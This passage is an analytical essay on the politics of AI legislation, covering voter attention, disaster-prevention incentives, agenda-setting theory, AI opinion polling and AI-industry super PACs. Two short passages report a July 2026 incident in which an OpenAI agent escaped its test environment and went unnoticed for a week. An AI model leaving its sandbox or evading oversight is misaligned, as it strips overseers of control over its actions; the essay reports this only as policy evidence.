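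The two studies can be reconciled by differences in how they reached legislators and which issues they covered. In New Mexico, the researchers gave legislators the results shortly before a vote on the question the poll had asked. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to a website, and most had no particular decision to make. New Mexico's legislators were also considering a one-time tax rebate, on which many probably had no fixed position. By contrast, few state legislators are undecided about abortion, and their party and most active supporters would object if they changed their minds because of a poll.

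Legislators may also not need accurate estimates of public opinion to vote as their constituents want. A legislator who thinks 55% of the district supports highway spending when 85% does badly underestimates support but still knows which vote the majority wants. In Kalla and Porter's early results, legislators who saw no polling on an issue said they would vote with the majority of their district about 80% of the time, excluding issues that closely divided the district.

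AI policy in 2026 was closer to the tax rebate than to abortion in that many voters sided with neither party on it, so legislators had more freedom to choose a position. A district poll on a specific AI bill, delivered by hand in the week of the vote, has a fair chance of changing some legislators' minds. That chance will probably shrink if the parties take opposite sides, and the poll can't help if leaders never schedule a vote.

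### Why preventing a disaster earns little credit

A legislator who knows that voters want protection from an AI catastrophe may still win very few votes by passing a law that prevents one. The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results in 3,141 counties between 1988 and 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning.

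Preparedness was a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more spending on it over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra 1% cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

in a single term. A levee goes on working after that, but it wears out, and a future saving is worth less than an immediate one. Healy and Malhotra assumed interest of 4% a year and wear of 6% a year, which come to about 17% and 26% over four years. Adding up the savings in all future terms gives

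$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

The $15 estimate is uncertain. The margin of error around the 0.105% implies first-term savings of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, though even the low end is a good return. The $15 is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list might save less.

Where disaster relief spending rose, the president's party gained votes at the next election, about 0.3 percentage points for each doubling. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Presidents and Congress behaved much as these incentives would suggest. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

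Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for this, and most of them apply to AI. People know when they receive a relief check, while the benefit of protection is spread thinly over everyone. Journalists cover rescues but rarely drainage projects. The benefit may arrive years after the president who paid for it has left office. Voters also can't see the disaster that was prevented. If a safety test stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, most people would notice nothing unusual.

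Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Prevention remained more popular than relief after people read arguments for both. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention, and real ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures.

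Both studies can be right. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the governor had spent, whereas few voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties would have known about a preparedness grant. Voters may be glad to reward prevention once they hear of it, but politicians gain little electoral benefit from it unless they can publicize it.

Politicians may not try to win votes by preparing for disasters, because they misread voters here too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research in which legislators typically thought the public cared more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicize a levee. Voters who don't hear about the levee can't reward the legislator for it, so the belief looks correct.

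Preventing AI disasters might be easier to advertise than building a levee, because AI makes news. But the public has experienced floods and knows what a levee does. Officials would find it harder to explain in an ad why a mandatory test of a model's biology knowledge was worth having.

### Short terms and shared benefits

Members of the House face voters every two years. Suppose an AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and a law would halve that chance. Out of 100 two-year terms, about 96 would pass without a disaster, with or without the law. In about two, the law would prevent a disaster and nobody would know. In the other two, a disaster would happen despite the law, and voters might well blame the people who had promised that the law would work. Any drawbacks of the law, such as delayed products, would arise in all 100 terms.

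These numbers are invented, and a higher risk would change the calculation. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, could be as little as three years away. A newly elected senator who believed that would think it could arrive during their six-year term. Short terms discourage action mainly when politicians think the danger is distant, so forecasts of faster progress give even a selfish politician more reason to act.

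Much of the benefit would also go to people abroad, who can't vote in British elections. If a British law made a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely, more than 99% of the people it protected would live outside Britain, while British companies and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The law might not reduce the danger much, either. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads a campaign on superintelligence, told Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models. A British law could set conditions for selling those models in Britain, but it couldn't directly control how companies train them in California or Hangzhou.

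The United States is in a better position, since it has more people and many of the leading companies. Its legislators worry instead that restricting American companies would help Chinese ones. A treaty could reduce both problems, but negotiating one takes years and gives an individual legislator little to claim credit for.

Laws against present harms mostly avoid these difficulties. A state law requiring chatbots to protect children is meant to protect children who live there, and their parents can see the new age check. This gives legislators a reason to start with such laws even if they consider catastrophic risk more serious. Whittlestone suggests looking for safety measures with similarly visible benefits, such as using AI to speed up vaccine development. This would appeal to ministers who want economic growth and could also protect against engineered pathogens. She warns advocates not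 to pretend that a measure serves one purpose when they want it for another.

### Making the case to legislators in person

Advocates can also try to persuade legislators directly. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how to get their attention. Working with an AI policy think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI. They randomly assigned whether each email featured expert information or a story, then tracked who engaged with the material. Legislators engaged with stories about as much as with expert information, which is surprising for such a technical subject.

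The experiment is a good test of how to get people in a busy office to open a link about AI. It can't show which approach would produce more bills or votes, because clicking takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything.

ControlAI asks British parliamentarians for somewhat more in its briefings on superintelligence. By July 2026, according to Ahmed, more than 125 had publicly backed its campaign. That is impressive for a subject few voters raise, but it is fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, and many of the supporters presumably agreed to a meeting because they were already interested. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of them the briefings persuaded.

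The campaign wants the government to formally recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but a parliamentarian can also back that publicly without agreeing to any particular bill. Supporters may have quite different aims, too. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean both guardrails and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Those aims are compatible, but a minister could satisfy the second by building data centers and do nothing about the first.

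The signatures could still matter later. Parliamentarians who have signed a public statement would find it awkward to vote against a bill that does what they asked for. Ministers deciding whether to give a bill parliamentary time can also see from the signatures that it would have supporters in several parties. Berger considers it significant that Britain's new prime minister has appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Ahmed doesn't report that the campaign caused the appointment, and a prime minister who mainly wanted economic growth from AI might have done the same.

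### Whether a low rank is reasonable

The explanations so far, ignorance and bad incentives, may not apply to every politician who neglects AI. Some may have thought about it and decided that other things should come first, and there is a decent case for this.

Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and what would prevent it. A legislator with no technical training can't settle those disputes, and most of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' surveys knew that they weren't well enough informed. A law based on the wrong theory might require tests that miss the real danger, or cost so much to comply with that only the largest companies survive. Technology also changes faster than statutes do. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, proposed more than a year before ChatGPT was released, had no specific rules for general-purpose models,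 and lawmakers had to add them later.

Some needs were certain and immediate. Millions of Americans were expected to lose health coverage in 2026, and Congress already knew how to prevent it. An hour of committee time had a fairly predictable benefit if spent on health insurance, but possibly none if spent on superintelligence.

Supporters of AI legislation can reply that disagreement among experts is a reason to learn more, and that some laws help people do so. Requiring companies to test models and report serious incidents would be useful under most theories of what could go wrong, and legislators could repeal the requirement if it proved pointless. Legislators who wait for experts to agree may also act too late, since a catastrophe is hard to reverse. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify a modest expense, which is why people insure their houses.

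The danger has also become less hypothetical. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the OpenAI agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realized it, according to Ahmed. The incident shows that a leading company could lose track of its own system for days, though not that a catastrophe is likely. A reporting law would address such lapses.

Congress usually doesn't have to choose between health care and AI, which weakens the argument from urgent needs. AI could rank tenth among legislators' priorities and still get a hearing and a short bill, as many subjects do. Floor time is scarce, but a reporting requirement needs far less of it than health care reform does.

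The case for giving AI low priority is therefore fairly good as an argument against detailed rules on how companies should build models, since legislators could easily get those rules wrong. It is much weaker as an argument against cheap measures that would help the government learn what the models can do and when they have gone wrong. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within three years would say that adopting only the cheap measures for now is too slow. Whether they are right depends on forecasts that legislators are poorly placed to judge.

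### Voters who might care later

Legislators also have to think about voters who aren't paying attention yet. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that before a vote, legislators routinely ask themselves what their constituents might think if an opponent brought it up in the next campaign. A legislator may therefore respect latent opinion, because it could become active during a reelection campaign.

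According to Arnold, voters are likely to punish a legislator only if they can trace a bad result back to that person. They need to notice the result, connect it with something the government did, and see what their own representative contributed. A recorded vote makes the last step easy. In 2026, Democrats suggested ad messages attacking Republicans who were on record voting for a bill with tax breaks for data center developers. Many voters had probably never heard of the bill, but they had heard about data centers and electricity prices.

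As long as there has been no AI catastrophe, a senator can vote against testing frontier models and expect few questions about it. After a serious accident, the same vote could end the senator's career. How much this worries legislators depends on how likely they think an accident is, and many of them may not take the danger seriously.

Arnold's theory is hard to test, since a researcher can explain almost any unpopular-looking vote by supposing that the legislator feared some future reaction. But in 2026 Abbott and Shapiro did behave as if they feared one, turning against data centers before voters had punished either of them over the issue.

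Legislators' fear of latent opinion doesn't always lead them to support a new law, because voters can trace a vote to a legislator more easily than they can trace inaction. If an AI bill dies in committee or a filibuster blocks it, most legislators never have to take a recorded position on its contents. Supporters may therefore gain from forcing a vote they expect to lose, since every vote against the bill gives a future challenger material for an ad.

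## How issues gain and lose attention

A challenger can use a senator's old vote on AI against them only if voters will give it some attention. Most people spend a few minutes a day on politics, enough to follow a handful of subjects. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so each subject added to the news leaves less attention for the others.

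Congress partly gets around this limit by dividing the work among dozens of committees, which can study different subjects at once. But party leaders, the president and the full chambers can handle only a few big matters at a time, and a controversial bill usually needs the attention of all three. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner compare this to a computer that runs many small jobs in parallel but has to do the large ones one at a time. Committees can therefore hold a hearing on AI every month without an AI bill ever reaching the floor.

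When one issue rises, others tend to fall because some totals are fixed. For example, the shares in a poll that accepts only one answer add up to 100%. If a war goes from 5% to 25%, all other issues combined fall from 95% to 75%, and each loses about a fifth of its share if the loss is even. An issue at 40% would drop to about 32%, which journalists would notice, but AI at 2% would drop to 1.6%, which still rounds to 2%.

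Political issues compete for attention, but the total can grow. In an election year, people may spend more time on politics and less on sports. Two issues can also gain attention together if people connect them, as many did with data centers and electricity prices. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expects AI to gain attention mainly through its connection to jobs, inequality and the power of tech companies. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because any rise in worry about jobs would count as evidence for it.

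### Alarm and fatigue

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that many public problems go through. At first only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. Enthusiasm fades as people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines, often as another issue alarms the public. After that the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programs that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

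Downs expected this pattern for problems that hurt a minority much more than everyone else, result from arrangements many people benefit from, and aren't exciting enough to hold the public's interest. So far AI fits the first two conditions fairly well but the third badly, because new models and strange accidents keep giving journalists something to write about. Downs's account suggests that alarm about AI will fade, but more slowly than alarm about most problems.

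Downs's cycle also gives advocates a reason to ask for permanent institutions while people are alarmed. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute has outlasted the government that created it. But Downs didn't say how long each stage lasts, so the cycle isn't much use for forecasting, though it is easy to find in hindsight.

### When a problem meets a proposal

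Attention often passes without producing a law. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, explains why. Problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem through statistics, complaints or a crisis. Specialists spend years on proposals, sometimes before they have a problem to apply them to. Political conditions change with elections and the national mood. A law becomes likely when all three come together, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window.

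Policy windows tend to close quickly, so someone has to have a proposal ready and push for it. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs. A think tank acted as one when it emailed state legislators about AI. Schiff and Schiff found that emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with a control group, and emails with stories raised it by 34%.

Changing how officials see a problem doesn't necessarily change what they do about it. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of US federal AI policy, found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at getting ethics discussed, but that officials mostly added it to an existing strategy of promoting innovation and competing with other countries.

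### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. In quiet periods, a small group of officials, companies and experts controls policy with little outside interference. Critics can break the group's control by changing how people see the subject and by taking it to another institution, such as a court or a different committee. Attention then keeps growing because each hearing makes news, and the news draws in more politicians.

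Nuclear power is a well-known example of how attention to an issue can change. In the 1950s most Americans heard about it as a source of cheap, clean energy, and a congressional committee that supported the industry oversaw it. As worries about safety grew, critics found other committees willing to hold hostile hearings and challenged new plants before regulators and courts. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

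Opponents of data centers had little hope of a federal law, so they took the matter to town councils and local ballots, where they nearly always won in November 2026. It is much less clear that attention will spread from data centers to the AI models that companies train in them.

On this theory, Congress's failure to pass a major AI law is weak evidence that it never will, because the years before a sudden change also look uneventful. But we can't use the theory to tell whether a quiet period will end in change or simply continue.

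Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied one common cause of sudden change, the focusing event. He defined it as a rare, sudden and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. This leaves officials and companies little chance to manage the news. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

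Although hurricanes struck more often, Birkland found that earthquakes led to more policy debate, largely because an organized community of scientists and engineers was already pressing for earthquake measures. An AI accident would probably have the most effect on the law if people could see the harm and organized groups already had a bill they wanted.

### Whether Congress or the public moves first

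Politicians and the public often talk about the same issues, but monthly polls rarely show which group raised an issue first. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) used Twitter to follow both groups day by day. They collected 651,116 tweets by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, and tweets by four samples of American users. Two samples had 10,000 party supporters each, defined as people who followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other. Another had 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and the last had about 25,000 people chosen at random.

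Barberá and colleagues used a computer model to sort the tweets into 100 topics, from which they identified 46 political issues, such as gun violence and Ebola. For each day, they calculated how much of each group's attention went to each issue. They then tested whether a change in one group's attention predicted a change in another's over the following days, while accounting for 36 large media outlets.

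The table shows how members of Congress responded when another group's attention to an issue jumped by 10 percentage points for one day. The figures are the total extra attention over the next 15 days, in percentage points.

| Whose attention jumped | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
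| People who follow major news outlets | 2.25 | about 1.75 |
| Random users | 2 | 1.5 |

The public responded less to Congress. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention to an issue by the same amount, Republican supporters raised theirs by only 1.25 points, and by only 0.75 when Democrats in Congress did so. But members of Congress talk about politics far more than other people do, so large increases in their attention are more common. Media outlets also influenced Congress and the public more than either influenced the media.

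Barberá and colleagues conclude that politicians rarely follow the general public. I read their numbers a little differently, because a jump in attention among random users had between half and two-thirds of the effect of a jump among supporters. The bigger obstacle to the public's influence is that random users pay so little attention to politics that a 10-point jump is unlikely.

These results show who took up an issue first, but they don't prove who influenced whom. Active party supporters may simply hear about a story a day before their representative does. Twitter users also aren't typical voters, and a tweet takes a politician much less effort than a bill.

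None of the 46 issues was AI, but Schiff (2024) applied similar methods to it in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. He compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary swing, members of Congress together posted about 1.5 more AI tweets that week than their usual 6.7, a 22% increase. When Congress's tweeting rose by a similar amount, public tweeting rose by only 2%.

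Schiff also separated tweets by theme. Congress clearly followed the public on AI and economic innovation, tweeting 20% more. The increase was 13% for ethics and 4% for international competition, neither statistically significant. Schiff takes this as evidence that the public has no special influence when it raises ethical concerns. However, 13% isn't far below 20%, and it amounts to about a quarter of a tweet per week. With so few tweets, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

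Congress evidently took up AI ethics without being led by the public. Over the three years, the share of AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half among members of Congress, and from 5–6% to 8% among the public. Experts and advocacy groups may have had more influence on Congress.

Schiff says his finding that the public leads Congress contradicts Barberá and colleagues' study. But his sample of the public consists of people who used #AI, many of whom presumably followed or worked in the industry. They resemble the attentive users in the earlier study more than its randomly sampled users, so both studies could be right.

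If the same pattern holds today, legislators will notice AI sooner when it worries their party's supporters than when it worries the average voter. This may be part of why Democrats in Congress are ahead of Republicans on data centers, which Democratic supporters strongly oppose.

### Concern about AI from 2022 to 2026

Few pollsters have asked people to rank AI in the same way for several years, but some have repeated questions about familiarity and worry since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew Research Center (2025) has tracked how many Americans have heard "a lot" about AI. TechSpot (2026) reports that the share of people who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 37% in 2021 to 52%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) report trends in whether people think AI does more harm than good. Rutgers University's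 *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports how many people are angry about AI.

| Share of US adults who | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have heard "a lot" about AI (Pew) | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | – |
| are more concerned than excited (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
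| expect more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| are angry about AI (Rutgers) | – | – | 19% | – | 30% |

Almost all of the rise in Pew's concern figure came between December 2022 and August 2023. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found a similar shift in Switzerland by comparing surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. Across seven uses of AI, such as hiring and decisions about releasing prisoners, the share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%.

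For the next two years, Americans heard more about AI without becoming more worried. Pew's figure hardly changed, and Gallup's fell by 9 points. These two years fit Downs's cycle quite well. Governments lost some interest too, as the renaming of the AI Safety Summit suggested.

Worry rose again in 2026. Gallup's harm figure returned almost to its 2023 level, and among adults under 30 it reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Gallup also found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier. Downs allowed for later bursts of interest, but this rebound is so broad that it looks more like a new period of alarm than the last stage of the earlier one.

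Some of the increase in concern may come from people who previously had no opinion. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, while the share who expected more good fell by only 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) had also found that positive feelings and concern both increased.

Answers to Pew's question changed little in 2026, perhaps because people can say they are equally concerned and excited. Those who choose that answer can become more worried without switching to "more concerned". The question is also about the growing use of AI in daily life, which may not make people think of layoffs. Whether American concern about AI rose in 2026 depends partly on the question, though most of these series went up.

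People in other countries are also growing more worried about AI, though they started out with a more favorable view of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that nervousness is rising but majorities in most countries still say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Whether fear of losing control fell by half

AI rose in importance more than any other issue in Blue Rose Research's polling over one year, according to Gizmodo. But some advocates cite a Seismic Foundation comparison in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both could be true, since Blue Rose asked American voters about AI as a whole, and AI could matter more to them because of jobs even if fewer people feared losing control of it.

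But the reported fall is doubtful. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, so the 67% would have to come from another survey, around 2023. A fair comparison would need the same question, answer choices and mix of countries. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, describes no earlier survey of this kind, and its key findings don't include a fall.

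Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60% in various polls, and cited Seismic's own report as one source. They would hardly have called concern steady if Seismic had found that it had halved, especially since a fall would have strengthened their argument that warnings about extinction don't work.

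The choice of which answers to count can produce a gap that large within a single poll. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) asked 1,509 Americans how concerned they were about the loss of human oversight in AI use. Of these, 85% were at least somewhat concerned, 58% were "very" or "extremely" concerned, and 31% were "extremely" concerned. Comparing the 85% from one year with the 31% from another would show a steep fall in concern even if opinions had not changed.

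A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 also makes a collapse look unlikely, at least in the United States. According to Futurism, 67% of respondents thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, which matches the supposed starting figure two years earlier, though the questions may well differ. The drop to 36% shouldn't count as a trend until someone publishes both questions side by side.

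The Blue Rose result is more believable because it fits the rise in other polls during 2026. But it is little evidence of how much people care, because Gizmodo doesn't report the size of the increase, and an issue that still ranked 29th of 39 afterward had plenty of room to rise.

### What the Iran war displaced

For several weeks in spring 2026, voters named the war with Iran as the most important issue more often than any other, according to Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026). By April 20–23, a survey of 2,000 registered voters had the economy back in first place at 29%, ahead of Iran, foreign policy and war at a combined 25%. Republicans still named the war more often than the economy, by 32% to 30%, while Democrats named the economy more often, by 29% to 22%.

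The war then largely disappeared from such answers. In Pew's July poll, only 4% of adults named foreign policy as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Part of the drop may come from the different question, since people can think a war is important without wanting congressional candidates to discuss it. When AP-NORC asked about the war directly in October, most registered voters still considered it important to their vote.

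The war also had a slower effect through gas prices, which gave people another reason to name living costs. This helped keep living costs at the top of the list even after the war itself was no longer there.

We can't tell from these polls how much attention the war took from AI, because AI had only a percentage point or two to lose. Worry about AI kept growing, though, so having a more urgent issue to talk about evidently did not reduce it. Quinnipiac published its 55% figure at the end of March, around the time voters were naming the war more than any other issue. The war did take up space in the news and time in Congress, and House leaders still plan to make ending it one of their early votes in 2027.

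### Which AI events people noticed

The clearest jump in concern came after a product launch, the release of ChatGPT, and not after an accident. Local officials' support for regulation rose over the same period. But the two Pew polls on either side of the jump were more than seven months apart. In between, researchers and business leaders published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The polls can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of these warnings.

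Search data suggest that the warnings did less to draw public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the letter, the statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news spread about Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents were suing OpenAI.

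Seismic predicted in July 2025 that a single scandal involving children could sharply shift opinion. The searches a month later give this some support, but a steep rise from almost nothing may still involve few people, and people who look up a subject haven't necessarily changed their minds. Gallup's harm figure rose by 8 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, but a year is too long to credit the change to one death, since people were also hearing about layoffs and data centers.

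The escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment in July 2026 seems to have had much less effect on the public. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it, and no poll has shown a change in opinion that clearly followed it. Birkland's account suggests this was partly because the harm fell on computer systems and few people could picture a victim. OpenAI also took a week to notice the escape, so the public could not learn of it as it happened. Legislators may still have taken it seriously, since they hear about such incidents from staff and experts.

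Data centers became a major issue without any single event on the scale of an oil spill. Each proposal alarmed one town, and developers kept proposing more in other towns. The fatigue Downs described has less chance to set in when new people keep learning about an issue as others tire of it.

### The window after the midterms

Early in 2026, Leicht predicted that Congress would do little on AI before the midterms and then have a brief chance to pass a substantial law. He expected that chance to end around late 2027, when presidential candidates began campaigning in earnest, because politicians who want to run on an issue benefit from leaving it unresolved. If he is right, the new Congress will have less than a year to pass such a law.

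In Kingdon's terms, the problem is now familiar, plenty of proposals exist, and political conditions have recently changed, though not completely. Leicht expected the president to sign a bill that passed Congress, because a veto would hurt Vice President Vance's hopes for the presidency. Trump's "VETO" hat on election night makes his signature less certain, at least for a bill that Democrats write.

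Leicht also pointed out that, before the midterms, Democrats had a good reason to wait, since they could probably get the same law later on better terms and with more of the credit. That reason still partly applies after the election, because a Democrat who expects the party to win the presidency in 2028 could decide to wait again and campaign against Republican inaction until then.

Strong attention could also produce a bad law. Leicht worries that legislators who feel they must act will accept broad preemption of state laws in exchange for rules that cover only a few present harms. He advises people who care about frontier AI to improve the bills that legislators already want, for example by getting tests for deception and flattery written into a child safety bill. A separate proposal on frontier models would be easier to drop when the bargaining got difficult.

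## How companies and campaign groups act when few voters are watching

Even if voters make Congress take up AI, hardly any of them will read the bill. Somebody has to decide which models it covers, what counts as a serious incident and how large the fines are. Companies pay people to follow these details, and campaign groups can afford to pay a few people to do the same.

### Quiet politics

The best-known theory of when this gives companies their way comes from *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011). The book compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. People lose their jobs in takeovers, but voters seldom think about the rules. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, managers of large companies got the rules they preferred in all four countries,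 whichever parties governed.

Culpepper argues that managers succeeded because they lobbied better than their opponents and because legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise. He considers these advantages more important than campaign donations. Managers could also join the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997 a former chief executive chaired a Dutch committee on corporate governance that included companies, pension funds and the stock exchange but no unions. Dutch companies ignored most of its forty recommendations, but managers still kept their defenses against takeovers, which was what they wanted most.

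These advantages shrink when voters start to care. Politicians see something to gain from the issue, journalists have a reason to learn the technical details, and legislators who defer to managers may have to defend that in public. Culpepper found this with executive pay, which angers people in a way that takeover law does not.

His evidence comes from case studies, and issues don't gain attention at random. Voters may notice an issue because companies have just caused a scandal, and the scandal could explain the companies' defeat just as well as the attention. But according to an article in American Affairs, Mark A. Smith found a similar pattern in a larger study of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless it had public opinion on its side.

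Voters pay more attention to some AI issues than to others. A planned data center can draw a crowd to a town hall meeting, but almost nobody outside the field has an opinion on how a law should define a frontier model. The theory therefore implies that companies will do badly in disputes over local permits, as they did in November 2026, and much better at influencing the wording of laws about testing.

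### Hearings, drafts and threats

Suppose a state legislator introduces a bill that requires safety tests for frontier models, and the committee holds a hearing on a weekday morning. Parents who worry about chatbots are at work, but the companies send representatives whose job is to attend. When a legislator asks whether a proposed test is feasible, a company's representative may be the only person in the room who has run one. Other groups can also attend such hearings. In February 2026, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, labor advocates testified alongside trade officials at a House hearing on AI at work.

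Legislative staff cover many subjects, so they often welcome draft amendments from someone who knows AI. If a bill covers models that cost over $100 million to train, a company lawyer might propose raising the threshold to $500 million, perhaps for a good technical reason. This could exempt most developers without changing the bill's title, and voters would still hear that the state had passed an AI safety law.

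New York's RAISE Act may be a real example. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, wrote it to require AI companies to report on safety and submit to independent tests. Transformer reports that the text became much weaker just before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, apparently at the request of Silicon Valley investors, though such requests leave little public record. In another case, one unnamed person close to the White House said that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had helped shape President Trump's order against state AI laws.

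Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. In 2024, the year before the first big AI super PAC, OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that covered many issues, including privacy and taxes. These totals leave out other spending, including most of the money companies give to think tanks and trade groups. Access to legislators is cheap compared with elections. OpenAI's 2024 total was less than a quarter of what one super PAC network later spent against Bores alone.

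Companies can influence policy without lobbying. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how successive Irish governments looked after American technology companies because Ireland's growth depended on their investment. A US official who wants data centers built and fears falling behind China has a similar reason to consider what AI companies want before the companies ask.

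Finally, a group can threaten a legislator's seat. Suppose it can afford ten expensive attacks per election. If it picked targets at random from the 435 members of the House, each member would have about a 2% chance of being attacked. If it targeted only members who lead on AI bills, each leader's chance would be 50% with 20 leaders and 10% with 100. The threat is therefore most effective against the first few legislators to act, especially when too few voters care about AI to reward them for it.

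### Two networks of super PACs

The cryptocurrency industry tried this approach first. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate race and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, according to The Argument. Other candidates presumably noticed that all three lost.

Leading the Future copied the model for AI, launching in August 2025 with around $100 million. Stan reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. By April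 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that funds a super PAC for each party. A month later Anthropic was still its only disclosed donor, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has also given an associated nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that none of it goes toward elections. This condition is a weak limit if the nonprofit has other money, because the grant lets it spend that money on elections instead.

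The companies' disagreement matters for Culpepper's theory, because legislators find it harder to defer to experts who contradict each other. His 2021 article describes how British banks stopped acting together after the financial crisis, once it was clear that the government would impose reforms. Each bank then fought over the rules that affected it most. When companies are divided like this, a government can play them off against each other. A legislator who hears from one AI developer that independent testing is unworkable can ask another developer whether it agrees.

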